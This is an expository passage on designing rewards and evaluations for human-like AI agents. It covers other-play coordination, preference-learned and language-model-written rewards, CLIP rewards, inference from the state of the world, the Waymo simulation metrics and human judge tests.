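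The replayed drivers also could not react to the agent. A real driver might brake for a car that cuts in, or be startled by one that waits too long.

### Avoiding arbitrary conventions

Another approach is to stop agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. Much of the research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), self-play agents might use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". This works between copies of the same agent but would confuse anyone else, because the choice of "blue" over "red" is arbitrary.

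Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a change to self-play that makes such codes useless. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping left and right in the corridor. In Hanabi, the five card colours can be rearranged in 120 ways without changing the game (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). Other-play applies a random relabelling of this kind to one partner during training. Because "blue" for one agent may be "red" for its partner, a code based on blue stops working, and the agents have to find signals that still work after relabelling.

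In the corridor, other-play swaps left and right for one walker half the time. If the agent keeps left with probability p, its average reward becomes

½[p² + (1 − p)²] + ½[2p(1 − p)] = ½

whatever the value of p, so neither side has an advantage. Now add another option, in which both walkers turn sideways and squeeze past in the middle. This is slower and earns 0.8, and it works only if both do it. It looks the same after left and right are swapped, so other-play chooses it. Two agents from separate other-play runs then earn 0.8 together, while two from separate self-play runs earn 0.5 on average, because half the pairs choose opposite sides.

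Other-play finds a solution that strangers could work out independently, but people rely on customs that nobody could work out from the rules. A driving convention, for example, has to pick left or right even though the rules treat both sides the same. Among people who keep right, the agent that turns sideways gets no reward.

Other-play improved coordination in Hanabi, both with unfamiliar agents and with people, so people presumably rely less on arbitrary conventions in Hanabi than on the road. But the designer has to list the game's symmetries, which is difficult for a complex task. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method that learns the symmetries instead, including some that go beyond relabelling. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) avoid the need for symmetries by training a series of agents. The first agent learns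 to play with a player that acts at random, and each later agent learns to play with the one before it. Their method also worked well with a program that imitates human play. Neither approach can identify arbitrary human conventions, such as which side of the road people drive on.

### What the designer has to learn from people

A reward can produce social behaviour that is useful under any convention, such as avoiding collisions and leaving room for others. The agent also learns to follow someone else's lead if it trains with varied partners. The designer can reward a known custom, such as following lane direction, if the state shows when the custom applies and a rule can detect whether the agent has followed it. Giving way at a junction is also a well-known custom, but it is harder to reward because the designer may not be able to write a reliable test for it.

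The designer needs information about people when the designer does not know the custom, or when people want something that the task reward leaves out, as the cook who prefers tomatoes does. This information need not be demonstrations. If self-play produces a few distinct conventions, the designer can observe some people and keep the agent whose convention matches theirs.

To find where a convention is missing, the designer can train several agents separately and pair them with one another. If each agent does well with copies of itself but the pairs fail, the reward probably leaves a convention unspecified, and the designer should look at what people do in that situation. Pairing will not expose habits that all the agents share, such as driving too fast, so they still need testing with people.

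## Rewards learned from judgements, descriptions and traces

People can recognise much human-like behaviour more easily than they can define it. For example, a designer who can't write a test for whether a car has given way at a junction can usually tell by watching a video. People can also describe such behaviour in a sentence, and their past actions leave evidence of it in their surroundings. These judgements, descriptions and traces can all supply a reward when nobody has written one or demonstrated the task.

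### Choosing between two clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on people's choices between short video clips. Besides the agent's policy, their system has a reward model, a network that predicts a reward for each step of behaviour. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and trains to maximise the return that the reward model predicts.
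2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, declares a tie or marks the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The reward model trains to predict the person's choices so far.

The reward model predicts choices with the softmax rule. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards over clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

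P(A) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

Suppose clip A shows a simulated body walking normally and has a predicted total of 1.5, while clip B shows it walking with its arms clamped to its head and has a predicted total of 0.5. The formula gives a probability of 4.48/(4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73 that a person will prefer clip A. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71.

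Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here the loss is 0.35 if the person picks A and 1.23 if the person picks B. The allowance for random answers limits how much a mistaken choice can add to the loss. If the totals differ by 10, one mistake gives a loss of 3 with the allowance and 10 without it.

With this method, Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Nobody could have demonstrated the movement with their own body, and a reward for it would be hard to write. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result from videos, so they report no success rate.

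They also tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the agent. About 700 comparisons usually gave results close to those from training on the written reward. In one task, a four-legged robot learned better from human judges than from a simulated judge that always followed the written reward. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the agent better than the written reward's bonus for staying upright. This is a small sign that people's judgements can convey the manner of a movement as well as its result.

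The human time is cheap because contractors took only three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, compared with $25 for computing. The method is on the fourth rung of the ladder of human data.

Agents can exploit the reward model because it can be wrong about behaviour that nobody has judged. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents playing the tennis-like game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training reduces this problem, since people then see the new behaviour and can mark it down.

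### Asking for "more human-like" instead of "better"

Christiano and colleagues told judges to pick the clip in which "better things happen", and listed what counted as better in each task. A designer who wants a human-like agent has to ask a different question. "Which clip looks more human?" may be too vague, because some of Milani and colleagues' judges thought about how a real person moves and others about whether a person was at the controls. For a game character, "Which clip looks more like a person playing with a controller?" is clearer. Christiano and colleagues did not try such a question, so the number of comparisons they used is only a rough guide to how many a designer would need.

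The designer should keep the task reward and add the learned reward to it, because an agent rewarded only for looking human could stand still, which people often do. Judges may also confuse success with human-likeness, so it would help to pair clips in which the agent makes about the same progress.

Clips of one or two seconds can show a trembling arm but not a habit such as circling a room. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips also kept their agent from finishing the first level of the game Q*bert when people judged them. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but took longer to judge. Judging 900 pairs of ten-second clips, shown side by side, would take at least two and a half hours.

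Judges also can't see everything that makes a movement human. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large turning forces at the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because people can't see those forces in a video. A designer who wants the agent to save effort should therefore add a penalty for effort to the reward and use the comparisons for what people can see.

People probably disagree more about what looks human than about which robot moved further, so 10% may underestimate the share of random answers. The designer can estimate this share by showing the same pairs to several judges. If the judges split 80 to 20 even on the clearest pairs, the share is 40%, because random answers are divided evenly between the two options.

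A learned reward for human-likeness may also make the agent exaggerate human behaviour. In Katayose's experiment with a Mario game, viewers rated one agent as more human than all three human players. An agent that maximises such ratings could overdo the flinches and hesitations that viewers associate with people. Comparing clips of the agent with clips of real players would reveal the exaggeration.

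### Reward code written by a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the human author of the reward function with GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. They gave it a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, which shows what the reward can refer to, such as the positions of the fingertips. Their system then repeats a cycle:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
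2. The system trains an agent with each function that runs without errors, and scores the agent on the task.
3. The system returns the best function to GPT-4, with its score and a record of how each reward term changed during training.
4. GPT-4 uses this feedback to write 16 new versions.

The record of individual terms helps GPT-4 find faults. For example, if a penalty stays near zero throughout training, it probably has no effect and needs a larger weight or a different formula. Leaving out this record lowered the average score on nine tasks by 28.6%.

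Ma and colleagues ran five rounds of the cycle for each of 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot, and repeated the whole process five times. On 24 of the tasks (83%), the resulting rewards did at least as well as those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Many of them had little in common with the human-written rewards. The comparison is reasonably fair to the human authors, because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for their rewards.

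The hardest task was making a simulated hand spin a pen. An agent first trained with one GPT-4 reward to turn the pen to random orientations, then with another to move it through the orientations of a spin in order. It completed many spins in a row, while an agent that skipped either stage completed none. The hand was human-shaped, but the researchers only counted spins and did not measure whether the fingers moved like a person's.

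The main obstacle to using the system for human-likeness is that it needs a score to choose the best function in each round. In Singh and colleagues' terms, the score is the designer's objective, and the code is only the reward that guides the agent towards it. If the score measures speed, the system finds rewards for speed. For human-likeness, a designer could use a measure of muscle effort, a comparison with averaged human records or the results of a judge test. GPT-4 would then find the reward's terms and weights, but the designer would still have to decide how to measure human-likeness.

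People can also replace the score with written comments. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and told GPT-4 what to correct. The resulting agent ran more steadily than the one trained with the best automatic reward, but about a quarter more slowly. Of 20 people who saw a video of each, 15 preferred the slower runner, which shows that people can prefer an agent with a lower score. However, they were not asked which runner looked more human, and the result rests on a single pair of videos.

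The cycle uses little human time but a lot of computing. One run of five rounds trains up to 80 agents, which would take one computer at least 40 days with the most advanced muscle-driven arms. Ma and colleagues found that the system did better when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one, than from nothing. They suggest that people are good at knowing which quantities matter but worse at combining them. A designer could therefore start the system from the penalties for effort and pain that already work for walking.

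### Instructions about order and manner

Some descriptions of human behaviour are about order, such as that a person clearing a table might carry all the plates before starting on the glasses. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two rewards for such instructions. One depends on the current state, the subtask the agent has just finished and the subtask it chooses next, so it can capture preferences about order. The other depends on the state, the current subtask and the action, so it can capture how to carry out each subtask.

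They compared this with a single reward that depends only on state and action. In both cases, the language model (GPT-4o) wrote 24 candidates for each of three simulated settings. The table shows what share of the agents that completed the task followed the instruction about order as well as possible.

| Setting | Instruction | Single reward | Two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Deliver all supplies of one type before switching | 12.5% | 77% |
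| Household | Alternate between carrying apples and eggs | 0% | 88% |
| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10% | 93% |

In the rescue and household settings, a single reward cannot express the instruction because the state doesn't record what the agent carried last, the same problem as with the two pillars in the corridor. Adding the last object to the state would presumably have helped the single reward too, so these two results support giving the agent the right memory rather than splitting the reward. The kitchen is a better test of splitting the reward because a single reward could express the chopping order there. It rarely did, because the code had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping.

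The single rewards also show how generated code can be wrong without producing an error message. One instruction was to keep away from a stool while fetching or carrying eggs. The single rewards penalised the agent for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an object, so it incurred no penalty for passing close to the stool on the way. In the rescue setting, some of the code used the agent's position to infer what it had last delivered, which led to unintended behaviour.

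Thirty people then watched videos from the rescue and kitchen settings and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. For order, the agents with two rewards scored 4.76 in the rescue setting and 4.47 in the kitchen, compared with 2.42 and 1.70 for the others.

These ratings measure how well an agent follows an instruction. They are evidence of human-likeness only if the instruction describes what people do, which the designer must already know. By contrast, Guo and colleagues (2025) and Luqman and colleagues (2026) measured human-likeness directly, but they trained their agents on demonstrations.

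### Scoring a picture against a sentence

A designer can avoid reward code altogether by asking a model to compare the agent's appearance with a description. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers and a sentence into another list of the same length. Treating the lists as arrows, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

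R = (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

where p comes from an image of the agent and q from the sentence. The reward is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a shortened list of two numbers, a sentence at (1, 0) and a picture at (3, 4) would give a reward of 3/5, or 0.6. If the agent's next pose moved the picture to (4, 3), the reward would rise to 0.8.

The researchers trained a simulated humanoid using only the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward. It succeeded in 100% of attempts, where success meant holding the pose for at least half the time. It also learned to stand, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts, and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The robot's rounded feet may make standing on one leg impossible. Standing with crossed arms looks much like ordinary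 standing, and the researchers think that CLIP could not distinguish the two poses.

Small visual changes had a large effect. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. Only the largest of four versions of CLIP worked at all. One of the researchers judged success alone, and the published rates come from the training run with the highest CLIP reward.

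CLIP scores one still image at a time, so this reward can specify a posture but not a movement. If the description were "a person walking", an agent could earn a high reward by freezing in mid-stride. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest using video models instead. CLIP's failures with subtle poses, such as crossed arms, are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, but human-likeness often depends on details at least as subtle.

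The method takes almost no human time because the designer only writes a sentence, but the researchers used four graphics processors just to render and score the images. The risk of reward exploitation is harder to assess, since an agent could find a pose, or an angle to the camera, that scores well without matching the sentence. The researchers left this question to later work and advised designers to monitor trained agents separately. The simplest check is to have people watch the highest-scoring agents.

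### Where the models' knowledge comes from

Rewards from language and vision models depend indirectly on human data, even though nobody records a person doing the task, because the models have learned from vast records of human behaviour. CLIP can recognise kneeling because it was trained on captioned pictures, many of which show people. GPT-4 was trained on text and code that people wrote, including descriptions of how people move and reward functions for other robots.

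These methods therefore need human data, though not demonstrations of the task. They belong on the second rung, along with cost functions borrowed from studies of other movements, although a learned model is harder for the designer to inspect than an effort formula. Adding people's comments on the agent, as in the running experiment, moves the method up to the fourth rung.

Where the data comes from also affects which behaviour the models rate as human-like. People photograph and describe striking actions more often than ordinary ones. A model may therefore recognise a lotus position but be unreliable at assessing how someone shifts their weight while waiting for a lift.

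### What people leave behind

People also reveal how they behave by how they leave a place. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. It is rewarded only for reaching the door. But a woman called Alice has been using the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been walking round it on purpose.

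Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on 60% of trips across the room, and a careful person breaks it on 2%. If Alice is equally likely at first to be either type, and the vase is intact after one trip, the probability that she is careful is 0.98/(0.98 + 0.40) = 71%. If the vase is still intact after five trips, the probability is 99%.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm does this for a whole set of reward weights θ. The probability of the observed state s₀ is the sum over every path that could have led to it:

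P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(path | θ), over all paths ending in s₀

The algorithm is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that uses only the final state of Alice's behaviour. It assumes that she follows a softmax rule and looks for the weights that make that state most likely.

In small grid worlds, the method inferred that the robot should avoid the vase. In another test, a robot with no task reward saw a basket of two apples beside some apple trees and correctly inferred that it should pick more. The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, because the vase would then be intact whether or not she cared about it. It also requires a model of how the world works, a set of features that might matter and a rough estimate of how long Alice has been there. The time matters because picking two apples in a few minutes suggests that she wants apples, while taking a whole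 day suggests that she hardly cares.

Listing every possible past is feasible only in tiny worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, extended the idea to simulated bodies by running time backwards. Their method first learns a set of features, and a network that guesses the previous state, from a body that usually moves at random. It then repeats these steps:

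1. Train an agent on the current guess at the reward.
2. Train a network to guess which action led to a given state.
3. Start from the observed state and use the two networks to simulate backwards for a few steps.
4. Start from the earlier state this reaches, and let the agent act forwards for the same number of steps.
5. Compare the features of the two paths. Raise the weights of features that are more common in the backward path, and lower the weights of those more common in the forward path.

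If the current reward wrongly favours breaking vases, the agent breaks the vase on the forward path, but the backward path starts from an intact vase. Comparing the two paths then corrects the weights.

In one test, the method received a single state of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, balancing on its front leg. From this, the runner learned to balance on that leg and hop slowly forwards, although it sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. Unlike a photograph, the state included the speed of every joint as well as its position. The low speeds showed that the body was balancing and not halfway through a somersault. Jumping was harder to infer, and the method needed 50 states to match it closely.

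The state came from another trained agent, not a person or an animal, so the experiment tests the inference but provides no evidence about human-likeness. The researchers judged the balancing by watching videos, after an attempt to measure its similarity to the original was inconclusive. A much simpler method, which rewards the agent for resembling the observed state, did better at running backwards but did not learn to balance. Given one state of running backwards, it scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for the full method and 13,361 for the agent that had supplied the state.

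Traces take no effort to collect, but interpreting them takes a lot of work. Lindner and colleagues had to train several networks for each behaviour, and found it hard to make the backward simulation accurate. Their method could reconstruct at most ten steps, which may be why the balance was unstable over longer periods. Reward exploitation is also a risk, because with a more flexible reward, the method could have settled on one that simply rewards the agent for being in the observed state. The researchers limited this risk by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of features learned beforehand.

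Traces are more informative about people's choices than about how they move. A path worn across a lawn shows which route people prefer but not how fast they walk or how they hold their arms. Even the choice may be unclear. If everyone in a corridor keeps right, people walking in opposite directions wear down opposite sides of the carpet, and the carpet would look the same if everyone kept left.

How much human data the method uses depends on the trace. A worn lawn summarises many people's behaviour, much like the averaged records on the third rung, but it trains the agent instead of helping the designer set weights. A snapshot of a person in mid-movement that includes the speed of every joint is one frame of a demonstration. Fifty such snapshots, the number needed for jumping, are close to a short recording and belong on the last rung.

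## Comparing the behaviour with human records

A designer who trains an agent without demonstrations may still have a few recordings of people to test it against. The weakest tests compare averages, and the strongest compare whole distributions of behaviour. An agent can pass any one of them and still behave in ways people don't, so designers need to know what each test misses.

### Averages and known patterns

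The easiest test compares the agent's average time, speed or error rate with people's. It catches gross faults, such as crossing a room in two seconds, but ignores how the agent moves. An agent can also score perfectly on some averages by doing nothing. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, point out that a simulated car can bring its collision rate to zero by never moving. The lowest collision rate is also not the most human one, since real traffic includes distracted drivers.

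Another common measure is the distance between the agent and the recorded person at each moment. It works badly when people have more than one reasonable choice. Suppose half of all walkers pass one metre to the left of a pillar's centre and half pass one metre to the right. An agent that always passes on the left has a squared error of 0 against half the recordings and 4 against the rest, an average of 2. An agent that walks straight into the pillar has a squared error of 1 against every recording, so it scores better. Some researchers let the agent produce several paths and score only the closest, but this ignores how unrealistic the other paths are.

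Known regularities, such as Fitts' law, are a stronger check because they link behaviour across many conditions. The designer can take the human values from published studies, and should compare the constants a and b as well as the fit, because an arm that took three times as long as a person to reach every target would fit the law just as well. Different mechanisms can produce the same regularity, though. For example, minimising jerk and moving quickly with noisy muscles both lead to smooth, bell-shaped speed curves.

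### Whole movements

For walking, researchers usually compare curves of joint angle or ground force over one gait cycle, from one landing of a foot to its next. A correlation compares only the shapes of the curves, so it could be a perfect 1 even if the agent's knee were bent 20 degrees too far throughout the cycle. Another measure is the share of the cycle that the agent spends within the human range. Schumacher and colleagues warn that a fairly natural gait can score low on this measure if its angles are slightly shifted. Their score covers only the hips, knees and ankles, so it does not directly penalise their 80-muscle agent for its unnatural ground forces.

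Two recordings of the same movement rarely have the same length. Dynamic time warping deals with this by pairing each moment of one recording with one or more moments of the other, always moving forwards through both, so that the total distance between paired moments is as small as possible. If the recordings are x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, …, the smallest total for the first i moments of one and the first j of the other is

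D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

Suppose a person's hand passes through positions 0, 1, 2, 3. An agent that passes through 3, 2, 1, 0 is at a distance of 8. An agent that passes through 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 is at a distance of 0, even though it takes twice as long. The designer therefore has to check timing separately.

The result also depends on whether the designer compares actions or states. Guo and colleagues applied time warping to both. On their scale, where 1 is human and 0 is random, the agent trained by behavioural cloning averaged 0.49 for actions but only 0.16 for states. Its commands were fairly human-like, but they moved the hand to places where people's hands had not been.

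### Whole distributions

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the agent's values would have to move, on average, to match those recorded from people. For a single quantity and two samples of the same size, the designer sorts both lists and averages the gaps between matching entries. If three people take 4, 5 and 6 seconds and the agent takes 5 seconds in each of three trials, the gaps are 1, 0 and 1 seconds, so the distance is about 0.67 seconds even though both averages are 5 seconds.

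The Wasserstein distance ignores order if the designer pools all the moments of a movement. A hand that moves from 3 to 0 visits the same positions as one that moves from 0 to 3, so the distance between them is zero. Pooling different situations also loses information. A traffic simulator could match the overall spread of speeds even if its cars raced past schools and crawled along motorways. Montali and colleagues found that Wasserstein distances over a whole dataset had limited sensitivity.

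A more flexible test is to train a classifier to separate the agent's behaviour from people's, then try it on recordings it has not seen. An accuracy of 50% means that it cannot tell them apart. A classifier can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure, including those in order and timing. With little data, though, it may learn too little to separate the two even when the agent is not human-like. It may also succeed for an irrelevant reason, such as camera noise that appears only in the human recordings. The designer should train a new classifier for the test, since an agent trained by adversarial imitation has already learned to produce behaviour that its own discriminator misclassifies.

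### What a walking score of 0.73 means

Schumacher and colleagues' best walking agent scored 0.73, meaning that its average curve lay within one standard deviation of the human mean for 73% of the gait cycle. The score is not a percentage of overall human likeness.

Suppose the standard deviation measures differences between people, and people's joint angles follow a normal distribution at each point of the cycle. A randomly chosen person then has a 68% chance of being within one standard deviation at any given point. The score averages over all the points, so the person's expected score is

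E[score] = average over the cycle of P(|angle − mean| ≤ standard deviation) = 0.68

An agent that follows the human mean exactly scores 1, far more than most people would get, so a perfect score can indicate too little variation. The score also uses the agent's average curve over many steps, so it would be the same whether the agent varied its steps as people do or repeated one step exactly.

The designer needs the spread of human scores as well as their average. If each person's deviation from the average knee bend lasts the whole cycle, about 68% of people score 1 and the rest score 0. If the deviations change quickly during the cycle, nearly everyone scores close to 0.68. A score of 0.73 would be unremarkable in the first case but might be unusually high in the second.

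The score also depends on whether the standard deviation measures variation between people or between one person's steps. Variation between steps is usually smaller, so if the standard deviation measured that, most other people would score well below 0.68. The published plots do not help readers check the score by eye, because they shade the range from the lowest person to the highest. With ten people, that range is typically about three standard deviations wide, while the scoring band is two wide.

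Every score therefore needs a human-against-human baseline. The designer scores each person the same way as the agent, but leaves that person out of the mean. With ten people, the expected score in the walking example falls from 0.68 to about 0.63, because the mean and standard deviation are estimates. The agent should aim for a score within the human range instead of the maximum.

Guo and colleagues build the baseline into their scale:

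score = 1 − (d_agent − d_human) / (d_random − d_human)

Here d_agent is the average distance from the agent's behaviour to people's, d_human is the average distance between people, and d_random is the distance from a random agent's behaviour to people's. In the example with times of 4, 5 and 6 seconds, two people differ by 1.33 seconds on average, while the agent that always takes 5 seconds differs from them by 0.67. If a random agent differs from them by 4 seconds, the first agent scores 1.25. It is closer to people than they are to one another, which again indicates too little variation.

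The human sample limits how reliable the baseline can be. Guo and colleagues kept only two or three recordings of each task for testing. If the baseline comes from those recordings alone, it is based on at most three pairs per task.

Traffic simulation has a similar problem. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) reports that a likelihood-based score was highest for scenes that no new cars entered. Suppose that no car enters 90% of recorded scenes and one car enters the other 10%. A simulated scene then scores 0.9 if no car enters and 0.1 if one does. A simulator that never lets a car in averages 0.9, while one that lets a car in 10% of the time, as in the recordings, averages 0.82. The paper replaces the likelihood-based score with one that compares the distributions of simulated and recorded scenes.

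### Keeping some records for the test

Human records used to choose the reward weights or the best saved copy of the agent can't also serve as the test, because the choice will favour whatever happens to match those particular records. Suppose ten training runs produce equally good agents with a true score of 0.60, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.05. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 0.68 on average.

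Schumacher and colleagues' 0.73 comes from records they had already used in both ways, so it may overstate how well the agent would match a new group of walkers.

The safest approach is to divide the people into three groups before training starts. The designer uses the first group to set the weights, the second to choose among trained agents, and the third for a single final test. The designer should split the data by person rather than by step, because steps from the same person resemble each other. If there are too few people for three groups, the designer can leave out one person at a time, repeat the tuning and selection without them, and test on that person.

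### Scoring simulated traffic

Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars, runs a widely used public test of this kind. Entrants simulate the traffic around a car, and the test compares the result with what happened on the road:

1. The simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded movement for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. It produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds.
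2. For each road user, the test makes a histogram of each feature, such as speed or distance to the nearest object, from the 32 versions.
3. At each moment, the test looks up what share of the histogram falls in the same bin as the recorded value. It combines these shares over time using a geometric mean.
4. A weighted average over features and scenes gives the final score, called realism.

The original version of Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark used nine features, covering motion, interaction with other road users and position on the map. Collisions and leaving the road counted double. The 2025 version also checks whether cars run red lights, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page.

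Montali and colleagues did not want to penalise a simulated car for braking a moment earlier or later than the real one, so the test ignores the exact timing of events. As a result, even a perfect copy of the recording scores less than 1. If a car stands still for half the recording and drives at a constant speed for the other half, half of the copy's speed values fall in each of two histogram bins, and the copy scores 0.5 for speed.

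Copies of the recordings scored 0.722 overall in 2023, which Montali and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit. This score compares each recording with itself, so it isn't a human-against-human baseline. Such a baseline would need many people to drive on from the same starting situation, but Waymo has only one recording of what happened after each start. A group of real drivers would presumably score lower than the copies.

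The test favours variation. A prediction model scored 11% higher when it produced 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times.

Waymo is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. The highest scores in recent papers are nearly equal. The table combines scores listed in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) with two from *AutoWorld* (2026).

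| Simulator | Realism |
|---|---|
| Every road user keeps its speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7855 |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |
| Copy of the recording | 0.8330 |

The four leading simulators all learned from recorded traffic. Their scores differ by 0.0013, while the best is about 0.047 below the copy's score. The 0.047 gap is approximate because Lu and colleagues take the copy's score from a 2024 paper, and Waymo changed the test in 2025. Scores from different versions of the test are not comparable. For example, Gigaflow's 0.62 comes from the 2023 version, as *TerraZero* (2026) notes, so it should be compared with the limit of 0.722.

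An agent can also score well overall and still have a serious fault. The figures in Lu and colleagues' table are consistent with an overall score weighted 20% for motion, 45% for interaction and 35% for the map. Cornelisse and colleagues report that driving agents trained by self-play without the human penalty scored 0.68 overall but only 0.22 for motion, with speed and acceleration among their weakest features.

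Errors in the recordings can lower the score of a good agent. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which faulty tracking made a real car appear to hit the edge of the road. An agent that avoided the edge scored much lower than one that sometimes hit it. The paper estimates that about 6% of validation scenes have this problem.

Waymo keeps the test recordings private and allows three test submissions every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a simulator to those recordings. Entrants can still train on the realism score itself. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward, so its high score is weaker evidence of realism than the same score from a simulator that never trained on it.

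*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) points out that most such benchmarks do not test what the surrounding traffic does when the self-driving car departs from its recorded path. This gap matters for anyone who wants agents to interact with people.

### Changing the conditions

Two agents can behave identically in one situation for different reasons, and changing the situation can reveal the difference. An agent that glides at a constant 1.04 metres per second matches the human time for a five-metre walk. Over 12.7 metres it takes 12.2 seconds, longer than any of Carlisle and Kuo's ten walkers took, because people reach higher speeds on longer walks.

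Matching how people respond to a change is stronger evidence for a reward than matching their steady behaviour. A designer can adjust a few reward weights until the agent walks like a person at one speed on level ground. If the agent also changes its gait on a slope as people do, with the same weights, the designer did not tune the weights to produce that match.

Suitable changes for a walking agent include another speed, a slope, a heavy bag or a push from the side. The designer should choose them before seeing the results and record at least a few people in the same conditions. The agent may need to practise on varied ground first, since a failure could otherwise be due to too little training instead of a bad reward. Practice is acceptable as long as it uses the same reward and none of the human records from the test.

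It also helps to compare how much the joint angles change between level ground and a slope. If the simulated knee is always 5 degrees straighter than a human knee because of how the body model was built, subtracting the level-ground angles from the slope angles removes that difference.

Schumacher and colleagues measured how far their agents walked on uneven ground, but not whether the agents kept their balance the way people do.

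*Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants* (Crowley, Cole and colleagues, 2025) borrows a more revealing test from research on babies, in which psychologists watch how infants approach slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges. Infants who have just learned to walk go straight over the edge, and an adult has to catch them. After several months of walking, they slow down and shorten their steps before they reach the obstacle. Adjustments made beforehand are the best evidence of planning, because a change of speed on the slope may just be a reaction to gravity.

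The researchers tested a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning, on the same obstacles. Cassie made 50 attempts at each of 101 difficulty levels, or 5,050 attempts per obstacle, whereas a baby tires after a few dozen. They measured whether Cassie succeeded, its speed on the obstacle, its speed over the last two steps before the obstacle, and how close the last step came to the edge.

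Cassie planned where to put its feet. After training on varied ground, it took its last step about 15 centimetres from the edge of the lowest drop-offs and about 8 centimetres from that of higher ones. But it hardly slowed down when approaching obstacles. In one example, its speed fell only from 0.83 metres per second at the easiest level to 0.76 at the middle of the difficulty scale. Unlike infants, it also did not learn to avoid impossible obstacles.

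The comparison with infants is qualitative because it uses general findings from earlier studies rather than measurements of infants on matched trials. It still points to a likely fault in the reward. Cassie lost reward whenever it departed from a commanded speed, and Crowley and colleagues suspect that this stopped it from learning to slow down. The same penalty would have seemed harmless on level ground, where a steady speed is appropriate.

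## Asking people to tell human from machine

In a judge test, people watch clips of the agent's behaviour next to a person's and try to tell which is which. Judges can react to anything in the clips, while a numerical comparison covers only what the designer chose to measure. The result depends on the clips, the question, the number of judges and the rule for passing, and a poor choice of any of these can make an agent look more human than it is.

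### Setting up the test

The two clips in a pair should differ only in whether a human or a machine controls the character. Devlin and colleagues had to edit their clips because the human players ended each recording by hand, which left their characters standing still for the last one to three seconds. A judge could have identified every human from that pause, so the researchers cut it. They also masked a computer name visible on screen and paired clips in which the characters were heading for the same place.

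For simulated bodies, *Animating Human Athletics* (2023) suggests showing simulated and recorded movement on the same computer-drawn figure. Faults in the data can still reveal which is which. In recordings, limbs sometimes seem to change length and feet slide along the ground, while a simulated runner may repeat its stride too exactly.

The designer should pick the agent's clips at random, since hand-picked clips test only its best behaviour. Showing judges a human clip and an agent clip together works better than showing clips one at a time. Any agent would fool a judge who calls every clip human, but a judge who must pick the human clip from each pair gets about half right by guessing. The designer should also vary which side the person appears on, and withhold the answers until the end so that judges don't learn to recognise the agent's habits during the test.

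It also helps to include an agent that judges should recognise as a machine. If they can't, they are probably not paying attention, or the clips are too short.

### From the BotPrize to the Navigation Turing Test

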